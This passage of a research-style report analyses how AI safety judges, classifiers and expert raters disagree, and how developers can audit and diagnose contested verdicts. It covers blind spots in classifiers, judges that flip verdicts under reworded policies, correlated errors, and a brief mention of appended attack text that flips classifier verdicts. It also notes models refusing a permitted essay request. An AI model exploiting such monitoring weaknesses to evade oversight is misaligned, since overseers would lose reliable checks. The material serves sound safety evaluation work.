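How much AI judges agree also depends on what they are asked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each response. One group of 56 queries concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics, and the other group of 300 asked for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses, with raw agreement in brackets.

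| Question about the response | Violence and other overt harms | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

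On overt harms, judges agreed most about refusal, which is usually explicit in the text. They agreed much less about whether the response was safe, and hardly at all about cultural sensitivity. Part of the problem is that a criterion can mean different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read one judge's explanations and found that it sometimes took the criterion "explanation" to mean giving reasons and sometimes giving evidence.

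The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret, because the model under test mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, while it usually answered the requests for advice. On the violent topics, the judges were often agreeing that a refusal was safe, so their agreement may not be due to violence being clearly harmful. The columns compare refusals with substantive answers as much as they compare violence with finance.

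The two groups came from an existing benchmark, so they are independent of the judges' verdicts. But they are grouped by topic, and nobody rated how severe each request was. A request for investment advice, for example, may be trivial or ruinous.

Most of the disagreement about regulated advice seems to come from consistent differences between judges. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded each answer in ten ways, each judge's safety verdicts matched across the versions between 78% and 99% of the time. Different judges' verdicts on the original answers matched 74% of the time. Running each judge more often would do little to reduce the disagreement between judges.

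The same study compares how the six judges and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled the queries themselves. The classifier labeled each query safe or unsafe, while the judges had a third option, "dual-use", for queries with both harmful and legitimate purposes. The classifier labeled 28.6% of the violent queries safe, whereas no judge labeled more than 7.1% of them safe. If dual-use counts as safe, the judges' rates range from about 6% to 42%, and the classifier's rate falls within that range. A developer who compares two-way labels with three-way ones has to decide how to count the middle category, and that decision can create or remove most of the apparent disagreement.

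### Safety classifiers on the same items

Several studies run open safety classifiers on the same items, and the classifiers' verdicts differ widely. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) collected answers from five language models to 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on. It ran Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 2B and WildGuard on every answer and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of the three flagged it.

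These classifiers can be expected to disagree because they cover different categories of harm. Llama Guard uses a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, while ShieldGemma covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard's categories also include privacy and misinformation. ShieldGemma also ran at the usual cut-off of 0.5, which can be far too high for the larger version of the model.

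The model that wrote Indira Saravanan and Fraser's questions also rated the severity of each one, so these ratings don't come from the three classifiers. Sorting the disagreements by severity rating would be a useful start, but the ratings describe the questions, and a very severe question can get a harmless answer.

Other comparisons report the percentage of harmful content each classifier catches, but not how often the classifiers agree. These rates are enough to calculate the minimum disagreement. If one classifier catches 80% of harmful items and another catches 30% of the same items, they must disagree on at least 50% of them, even if the first catches everything the second does.

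Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers and other moderation systems on items that they generated from more than 150 real safety policies. These are the minimums for two of the systems, Granite Guardian 3B and ShieldGemma 9B:

| Domain | Harmful items caught by Granite Guardian 3B | Harmful items caught by ShieldGemma 9B | Minimum disagreement on harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
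| Finance | 86.0% | 1.0% | 85.0% |
| Social media (messaging) | 81.6% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 90.0% | 51.9% | 38.1% |

The finance figure is far too large for borderline cases alone to explain. ShieldGemma's four policies don't cover insider trading or money laundering, so it would presumably pass blatant examples as well as subtle ones. Disagreement caused by gaps in policy coverage doesn't necessarily fall as severity rises.

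*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* reports a similar spread for more familiar harms, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. It tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples. The best, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, caught 84.0% of the unsafe content, while others missed up to 75%. The best and the worst must therefore have disagreed on at least about 59% of the unsafe samples. Neither study breaks this down by the severity of individual items, so we can't tell how many of the disputed items were near a threshold.

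*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives examples of disputed items. A Qwen model used as a judge and the classifier Llama Guard 3 each labelled the same 5,040 outputs. The Qwen judge flagged intermediate cases, such as general explanations of how lock-picking works, which Llama Guard passed because they contained no direct instructions for an attack. But Llama Guard also flagged some plain refusals, such as a model saying that it couldn't help make a firearm untraceable, apparently because the refusal mentioned the harmful topic.

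Errors like that cause disagreement at the harmless end of the scale. For one of the six models tested, Llama Guard flagged 124 of 840 outputs and the Qwen judge flagged 48, so they disagreed on at least 76. The counts don't show how many of those disagreements involved refusals.

Online advertising provides a loose parallel. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares commercial services that tell advertisers which news pages to avoid. In one comparison, IAS flagged 66 article categories that Oracle passed. IAS rated 39 of these low risk, 26 medium and one high. This fits the idea that disagreements tend to be about milder content, but the ratings come from one of the two services that disagree, and IAS may give most of its flags a low rating whether or not Oracle agrees.

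### Classifiers against labelled severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing the missing plot. The team worked with ethics specialists to write severity rubrics for 11 harmful topics, with level 0 for safe responses and levels 1 to 4 for increasingly harmful ones. On invasions of privacy, for example, a level 1 response discusses the subject, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 detailed instructions, and level 4 instructions that someone could act on immediately. Experts checked and labelled each of the 988 responses in the test set, so the severity labels don't depend on the classifiers being tested.

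Yin and colleagues found that existing classifiers did worse on less severe responses. The probability a classifier assigned to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with severity, and all the models tended to be overconfident about milder cases. These results are good evidence that classifiers make more errors just above the threshold. They also mean that a score near 0.5 does not reliably indicate an intermediate case.

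It isn't direct evidence of disagreement, though. Suppose two classifiers each catch 95% of level 4 responses and 60% of level 1 responses (these rates are invented). If they err independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of the level 4 responses and 48% of the level 1 responses. If they miss exactly the same responses, they will never disagree, and both will miss 40% of the level 1 responses. Classifiers trained on similar data could well be closer to the second case, which would make disagreement a poor guide to where the errors are.

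*ReasoningShield* (2025) tests a classifier that reads the reasoning some models write before they answer and labels it safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Three researchers labelled the test items independently, and at least two had to agree on each label. The classifier's F1 was 93.0% for safe items, 82.4% for potentially harmful ones and 91.9% for harmful ones. Some errors on potentially harmful items came from misinformation that the classifier lacked the knowledge to recognize, and others from cybersecurity content presented as education or simulation.

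We would expect most of that dip in any middle category. The classifier can confuse potentially harmful items with either safe or harmful ones, so the middle category takes the errors from both boundaries. If the three categories are the same size, and errors occur equally in both directions and only between neighbours, the middle category's shortfall from 100% should be the sum of the other two categories' shortfalls, or 7.0 + 8.1 = 15.1 points. That predicts an F1 of 84.9%, only slightly above the actual 82.4%. Developers still have to deal with the middle category's extra errors, but those errors aren't evidence that either boundary is unusually difficult.

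However, the test may be too easy in the middle of the severity scale, because it leaves out every item on which the three researchers all gave different labels. Those items are probably among the hardest.

Poor results on intermediate cases can also come from a lack of training on them. He et al. gave their four-action test (allow, warn, review, refuse) to several existing models. On requests, GuardReasoner-VL 7B, a classifier built for binary decisions, scored an F1 of 0.5% for warn and zero for review. Their own model, trained with all four actions, reached 76.2% for warn and 61.3% for review, much higher but still below its scores for allow (82.9%) and refuse (80.8%).

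Kang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks by taking harmful items that the five strongest classifiers had all flagged and appending text designed to change the verdict. On items based on the EU's AI Act, the attacks succeeded less often when the item concerned a practice the Act bans than when it concerned a less strictly regulated risk. For WildGuard, the success rate on banned practices was close to zero. The Act defines these categories independently of the classifiers, but it ranks types of conduct, so an item about a banned practice can still be mild.

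A team could make the missing plot without new severity labels by running several classifiers on Yin and colleagues' 988 responses and counting how often each pair of classifiers disagrees at each severity level. If the levels are about equal in size, each would have nearly 200 responses, enough for a reasonably precise rate. The main limitation is that language models wrote the responses to fit particular severity levels, so the set may contain fewer awkward, mixed cases than real traffic does.

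## Where the pattern fails

Even if disagreement peaks near the threshold, a developer who spends only on the middle of the severity scale can miss important problems. Experts can disagree about replies to people in serious danger. AI judges can change their verdicts on clear cases. Several signals can also agree on a wrong verdict, and then comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Experts and high-risk conversations

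In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbot models to invented messages about mental health problems of low, moderate or high severity. After a 90-minute calibration session, they scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, including potential harm, correctness, empathy and boundaries (how clearly the chatbot explained its limits).

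Disagreement was lowest at moderate severity, the opposite of the usual pattern. It was measured by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the raters' scores and their mean (0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5). Across all eight factors, the deviation was 0.552 for high-severity messages, 0.497 for moderate and 0.512 for low, with 120 replies at each level.

These differences are too small to be convincing. Jafari and colleagues report no test or interval for them, but they do report an interval for a difference between topics. With 36 replies per topic, the deviation was 0.137 higher for replies about suicidal thoughts than for replies about ADHD (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). If scores vary about as much within severity levels as within topics, the 0.055 gap between high and moderate severity has an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.12. The real uncertainty is probably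 larger, because the 120 replies at each level appear to answer only 30 different messages.

There is better evidence that disagreement depends on the topic. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of the set. The average deviation was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, against 0.461 for ADHD. The paper calls suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, but hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation, at 0.602. The p-value of 0.022 comes from a comparison with ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

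Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists differed in their tolerance for risk and in how directive they thought an AI should be. Interviews support this. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, while another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. A third wanted chatbots to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries.

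Steady differences like that account for much of the disagreement at every severity level. Differences between the psychiatrists' average scores on each factor alone produce a deviation of at least 0.32, compared with 0.52 overall. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the rest comes from their own inconsistency.

"Severity" here also describes the user's condition, and a reply to someone in grave danger can be perfectly safe. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity of potential harm were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. (Jafari and colleagues treat high scores as signs of greater harm in one passage, but the published rubric reverses that scale.) So the study doesn't show that experts disagree most about the most harmful replies. It does show why a developer shouldn't classify every conversation about suicide as "clear"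 because the subject is grave. The developer needs to rate how severe the harm from the reply could be, and experts may disagree about that.

### Verdicts that change on clear cases

A judge's verdict on a clear case should not change when the policy is reworded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on 300 records of what AI agents did. The records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark whose human labellers gave each record one label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The paper calls a record clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ, so the distinction doesn't depend on the judges under test. The sample contained 150 of each, although only about 10% of the benchmark is ambiguous.

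They then reworded the safety policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three people checked every rewording against six criteria, including whether it kept the same exceptions, default verdict and severity threshold. A rewording passed only if all three agreed that nothing had changed. About 97% passed the first time, and the team replaced the rest with new versions until those passed.

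To measure self-noise, each judge assessed each record three times under the original policy at temperature zero. The extra flips in the table are those left after subtracting self-noise.

| Judge | Self-noise, all records | Extra flips, clear records | Extra flips, ambiguous records | Share of all flips that were on clear records under equivalent rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 18% |
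| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 21.5% | 25.9% | 29% |

Gemini's rates of extra flips count malformed answers as flips. Without them, its rate on clear records is about 6.5%.

Weng and colleagues emphasize the last column, which runs from 18% to 43%. These figures are shares of all observed flips, not the chance that a clear case flips, and they still include self-noise. They also depend on the design of the test. For DeepSeek and Claude Haiku, two-thirds of the records were clear, and three of the five rewordings were equivalent (the other two deliberately changed the policy's emphasis). If neither the type of record nor the type of rewording made any difference, 40% of the flips would still involve clear records and equivalent rewordings.

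The extra flips were about as common on clear records as on ambiguous ones, though three of the judges saw only 50 ambiguous records, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. In the running example, Claude Haiku's rates would produce about 2,970 extra flips among the 90,000 clear cases and 400 among the 10,000 intermediate ones, so clear cases would account for 88% of the extra flips. If each clear case has one right verdict, one of the two verdicts in every flip must be wrong. An extra flip rate of 3.3% on clear cases therefore implies an average error rate of at least 1.65% across the two wordings, more than the 1% that the example assumes.

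In one clear case, an agent found public health information and republished it in a blog post. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek agreed on all three runs under the original policy. After the policy was reworded with synonyms, DeepSeek called the post unsafe because the agent had not checked the copyright. It also called the post unsafe when the policy's exceptions were moved to the front.

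GPT-5.6-sol, a larger judge, did better. It flipped no more often after equivalent rewordings than on identical reruns (a difference of −0.8 percentage points), where its flip rate, or self-noise, was 6.3%. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips under equivalent rewordings were on clear records. Since it flips about as often when nothing is reworded, those flips are weak evidence that wording affects its verdicts, but they are a reason to worry about its self-noise.

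Weng and colleagues treat the range of 18% to 43% as an upper bound, because some rewordings move an exception to the front, which might draw attention to it. Without those rewordings, the range is 15% to 34%. Some of the synonyms are also debatable. For example, a lawyer might not accept "confidential data" as equivalent to "private information", or "consent" as equivalent to "authorization".

The results also depend on the policy, so a developer has to run the test on its own policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest extra flips of the four smaller judges (1.1% over all records) to the most (6.1%), while Claude Haiku's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%.

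Some cases that are clear to people may not be clear to an AI judge. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four smaller judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on clear records, nearly always from unsafe to safe. People gave those records the same labels under both standards. The two written policies may differ more than the standards people used, or the judges may be more easily swayed than people.

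The judges mostly flipped on different records. In every pair of judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the records where at least one did. Comparing several judges would therefore expose many of these errors.

### Errors that signals share

Comparing signals fails when they make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for models having the same developer.

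Those percentages don't apply to yes-or-no safety verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong about whether a reply is harmful must have given the same verdict. For these verdicts, it matters how often both judges are wrong. A common measure is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how often AI judges pick the same response as humans, using 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the human label 71% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, even though the models come from three different companies. Five small open models matched the human label 65% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.29. The majority vote of the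 three frontier judges matched it on 68% of pairs, slightly less often than the average judge among them.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an effective number of votes. With n judges and an average correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.60 reduces random variation only about as much as averaging 1.4 independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

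Kohli's study also shows that judges can be unanimous and wrong. Nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) they disagreed with the human majority. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. But the panel made 251 errors on the other 681 items, so checking only the items on which the judges disagreed would still have found 90% of its errors. The study's items are not about safety, and Kohli deliberately included many that divided the human labellers.

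Wrong reference labels could also explain shared errors. When a label is wrong and every judge is right, all the judges appear to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate judges, because these false errors make up a larger share of their total. Suppose two judges are each marked wrong on 8% of items, and in half of those cases the label is wrong and both judges are right. Even if their real errors are independent, the measured correlation is 0.48. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer, Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges were marked wrong on about 8% of pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A modest number of wrong labels could therefore explain much of that result, though nothing shows that they do.

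Bad labels seem less likely in some cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors made by a decision model, a cheaper type of judge, and gave the same items to three language-model judges. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. Twelve of the errors concerned health answers on which the physicians had been unanimous, and the language models repeated the error in at least 30 of the 36 verdicts on those answers.

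The running example shows what shared errors do to a budget. If two signals each err at a rate e and their errors have a correlation of r, then

share on which both are wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

share on which they disagree = 2(1 − r) × e(1 − e).

The example so far has assumed that the two signals' errors are independent within the clear cases and within the intermediate ones. The errors still have a correlation of 0.20 across all 100,000 exchanges, because both signals err more on the intermediate cases. If the correlation within each group were 0.5, the overall correlation would be 0.60, the same as for the frontier judges on safety data.

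| | Independent within each group | Correlation of 0.5 within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases: signals disagree | 1,782 | 891 |
| Intermediate cases: signals disagree | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Clear cases: both wrong | 9 | 455 |
| Intermediate cases: both wrong | 900 | 1,950 |

The number of contested items halves even though each signal is exactly as inaccurate as before. The errors they share rise from 909 to about 2,400. The increase is proportionally greatest among the clear cases, where shared errors rise from 9 to about 455.

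Labelling only contested items would miss every error the judges make unanimously, and weighting can't correct for this because the unanimous items have no labels to weight. Running the same judges again would add little if they make the same mistakes consistently. Another signal helps only if it is correct on items the others misjudge. Signals that work in different ways, such as the probe and the classifier in Anthropic's live system, may share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open judges on RewardBench, but the small judges were wrong about a third of the time, so adding one would create many false alarms.

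### Auditing unanimous verdicts

The remedy is to have people carefully label a random sample of the items on which all the signals agree. The labelers shouldn't see the signals' verdicts or start from an AI model's draft labels, which could contain the same mistakes.

Suppose the audit finds no errors. If the true error rate among unanimous verdicts is p, the chance of finding none in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

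(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. With no errors in 3,000 items, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, an audit of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error.

In the running example, the two signals agree on about 94,000 exchanges if their errors are independent within each group, and 1.0% of those verdicts are wrong. With the higher correlation, they agree on about 97,000, and 2.5% are wrong. An audit of 3,000 of these exchanges would find about 29 errors in the first case and 74 in the second. An audit of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the first case and would almost certainly find one in the second. A developer can therefore start with a few hundred and go on to 3,000 only if it needs a tighter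 bound. If an audit of 3,000 found one error, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.16%.

Auditing 3,000 items would take 120 hours at 25 items an hour, the rate at which Ding and colleagues' raters worked from scratch. The rule of three also assumes that the auditors catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. Auditors can also raise false alarms, especially near the threshold, so someone else should review each apparent error. When experts differ as much as the three psychiatrists did, one expert's objection to a unanimous verdict may reflect a different standard. The developer would need to settle what the policy requires before counting the verdict as an error.

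The bound applies only to the group the developer sampled as a whole, not to smaller groups within it. If conversations about suicide make up 1% of the unanimous verdicts, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 bounds their error rate at only about 10%. A developer who wants a useful bound for those conversations has to sample them separately. Unanimous "safe" and "harmful" verdicts also need separate samples, because an error in a "safe" verdict means missed harm, while an error in a "harmful" verdict means a harmless reply was blocked.

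An error rate of 0.1% can still be too high, because it would allow up to 10,000 errors among 10 million unanimous verdicts. To bound the rate at one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million labels with no errors, so random audits can't rule out rare but catastrophic failures.

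## How to find out why an item is contested

When two signals disagree about an item, the right response depends on the cause. If an AI judge changes its verdict at random, the developer can take the majority verdict over several runs. If two raters read a vague clause differently, a majority vote hides the problem, and someone has to rewrite the clause. Five causes are common, and each has its own test.

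| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-noise | Repeat the item with the same signal | The verdict changes | Combine several runs, or replace the signal |
| Different thresholds | Swap in a strict policy, then a lenient one | The signals agree under both | Define the threshold with examples, and reset cut-offs |
| Gap or conflict in the policy | Ask which clause each signal applied | They cite different clauses, read one clause differently, or find none that fits | Rewrite the clause, or rank the clauses that conflict |
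| Missing context or expertise | Add the missing facts, or ask an expert | The verdicts converge | Show the full exchange, or send such items to experts |
| Plain error | Compare with an adjudicated answer, which careful reviewers have worked out from the policy | One signal contradicts it | Correct the label, and retrain the rater or model |

An item can have several causes at once. Raters may use different thresholds, for example, because the policy doesn't define one.

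*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar list, based on a review of 132 papers and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling projects. It separates ambiguity, where the instructions contain too little information, from impossibility, where the item itself contains too little. It also includes subjectivity, where the answer depends on the rater's own values, and identity, where the wrong kind of rater did the work, such as an AI model labelling items meant to capture human preferences. In the table above, subjectivity belongs with gaps in the policy, because the developer has to decide whose values to follow or whether to accept more than one answer.

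Mixing up the causes can be unfair as well as wasteful. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement as careless work and rejected large numbers of raters without paying them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new raters would have disagreed too.

### Running the tests

The first test is to repeat the same judgment with nothing changed, because self-noise, the variation between those repeats, can distort the result of every other test. A different verdict after a policy swap is weak evidence that the policy mattered if the verdict would have changed anyway.

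A few repeat runs can easily fail to show that a judge's verdict on an item is unstable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge compared 50 pairs of chat answers ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about 32% of the time, roughly the rate expected if a judge gives one verdict on 80% of runs and another on 20%. Three runs of such a judge would all match about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), but ten runs would all match only 11% of the time.

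The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* also varied by question. They changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, but on many questions they never did, and on a few they did close to half the time. A developer therefore can't learn much about a particular contested item from the average self-noise rate, and has to run the judge on that item several times.

An AI judge's verdict can be consistent across repeated runs and still depend on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly consistent on repeated comparisons from one benchmark (an alpha of 0.98), but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of items. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as consistent on repetition, and the swap changed only 2% of its verdicts. A judge that compares answers should therefore be run on each pair in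 both orders.

Human raters need retesting too, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported doing so. Researchers haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two ratings, but the gap should be long enough for the rater to forget the first answer.

For the policy swap, the developer writes one policy that plainly forbids the disputed behaviour and another that plainly allows it. If both signals flag the item under the strict policy and pass it under the lenient one, they probably disagreed because their thresholds differ. The test also needs control items whose verdicts should stay the same, such as a clearly harmful reply that even the lenient policy forbids. Otherwise, a judge that passes everything under a lenient policy would look like one that applies the policy correctly. If a classifier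 takes no policy as input, the developer can move its cut-off instead.

Asking a rater or AI judge which clause they applied takes little effort, but the answer may be wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and that AI models' stated reasoning has the same weakness. The developer can check the answer by changing the cited clause and running the item again. If the verdict stays the same, the clause probably wasn't the reason. If it changes, the developer should also test a few rewordings that keep the clause's original meaning, since rewording alone can change a judge's verdict. This test gives firmer evidence than reading the disputes afterwards and assigning each a cause, as Pan and colleagues did with Omni-SafetyBench.

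Adding one fact at a time helps to test for missing context. The labelling process itself may have removed the missing fact. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees, who had crowdworkers judge how clear websites' terms of service were, had to decide whether to remove the page formatting. Removing it made the text easier to read but risked losing the bold type and font sizes that affect clarity.

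An expert can supply missing facts but may not be able to settle a dispute about values. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging can't resolve the differences among their three psychiatrists, and a fourth psychiatrist would probably have added another opinion.

The check for plain error comes last because it requires an answer that follows from the policy. Reviewers should work without seeing the disputed verdicts and name the clause that decides the case. If they can't agree on a clause, the item goes back to whoever writes the policy.

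### The Wi-Fi reply, test by test

The Wi-Fi exchange from the start of the report shows how to use the tests together. The model explained weak router settings to a user who wanted to get into a neighbour's network. The rater flagged the reply, but the classifier passed it, and so did the judge, which scored it 6, one point below its threshold for flagging. The exchange and the results that follow are invented.

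The developer runs the judge ten more times, and it gives a score of 6 in nine runs and 7 in the other. The rater sees the exchange again two weeks later, mixed in with other items, and flags it again. Self-noise isn't the main reason for this disagreement, though it could cause an occasional one here.

Next, the developer replaces the policy with a strict version and then a lenient one. Under the strict version, which forbids any information that would help someone get into a network without permission, both the rater and the judge flag the reply. Under the lenient version, which forbids only instructions that someone could follow from start to finish, both pass it. They also give the expected verdicts on the control items. So they seem to understand the reply in the same way but disagree about how much help is too much.

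When the developer asks which clause each relied on, the rater cites a ban on helping people break into networks, and the judge cites a clause that allows explanations of common security flaws. Both clauses apply to the reply, and the policy doesn't rank them. When the developer removes the clause the judge cited, the judge's score rises to 8 on every run, so that clause probably affected its verdict.

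A network engineer then explains that the weak settings appear in many public guides, and that knowing them isn't enough to get in but does show the user which routers to try. The rater and the judge both keep their verdicts after reading this.

The original policy supports both verdicts, so there is no adjudicated answer to check against until its owners choose one. They decide that explaining a flaw is acceptable unless the user has said they want to get into a system that isn't theirs. They add two examples to the policy, showing that the same explanation is acceptable when given to a student but not when given to this user. Under the new policy, the reply is a violation, and the judge flags it on all ten runs.

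The classifier still passes the reply. A cut-off of 0.25 would catch it, but might also block the student's, which contains almost the same words. The developer instead labels more pairs like this for the classifier's next training. The developer records the original dispute as a policy conflict, since counting it as the judge's error would make the judge look worse than it was.

Doing this for all 5,982 contested items in the running example would be impractical. A random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate how common each cause is, with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. If half the sampled items involved the same two or three clauses, rewriting those clauses would be a good place to start.

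### Stress-testing a specification

A developer can also look for conflicts between clauses before users run into them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this for model specifications, which set out how a developer wants its models to behave.

The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in each pair. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

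Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it) and then placed the twelve answers on that scale. The disagreement on scenario x among a set of models M is

D(x, M) = max over v in {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i in M}),

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score on value v, and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1 on following the user's instructions, and 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 on giving sound business advice. The standard deviations are about 2.3 and 0.5, so D is 2.3. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

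Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the full April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification and marked answers from five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The judges' majority verdict went against all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. These figures count "ambiguous" as a failure, so some of those failures may not be real violations.

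Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, since at least one of them should have been acceptable. In one case, helping the user broke a safety rule, but refusing broke an instruction to assume good intentions. This argument is reasonable for the 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios where all five answers failed. In the rest, at least one answer passed, so a high D alone doesn't show that the specification contradicts itself.

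A low D doesn't show that the specification is sound, either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the specification includes an instruction to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. Their answers barely differed, so a search for high disagreement would have missed the conflict between that instruction and the one about factual accuracy.

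The score D compares different answers to one request, whereas agreement between judges concerns their verdicts on one answer. Models can therefore answer a request differently even when the judges agree on every answer. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The specification had no rule that distinguished these more helpful refusals from the rest, but the judges still agreed that every answer complied.

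Across 5,000 answers, the AI judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of answers, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Lin's identity splits disagreement into the part that comes from one judge flagging more often than another and a remainder.

| Pair of judges | Disagreement | Gap in flag rates | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet / o3 | 32.5% | 12.6 points | 19.9 points |
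| Claude 4 Sonnet / Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 11.6 points | 16.0 points |
| o3 / Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 1.0 point | 22.2 points |

In every pair, most of the disagreement comes from the judges flagging different answers. Self-noise probably accounts for part of the remainder, but Zhang and colleagues read some of the disputes and found that most came from different interpretations of the specification. For instance, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The o3 judge passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude flagged it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Claude was more lenient on a reply about how banks assess loans, while o3 objected that it had no disclaimer about financial advice. Changing either judge's threshold wouldn't resolve both cases, but adding a sentence about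 omissions and another about disclaimers to the specification might.

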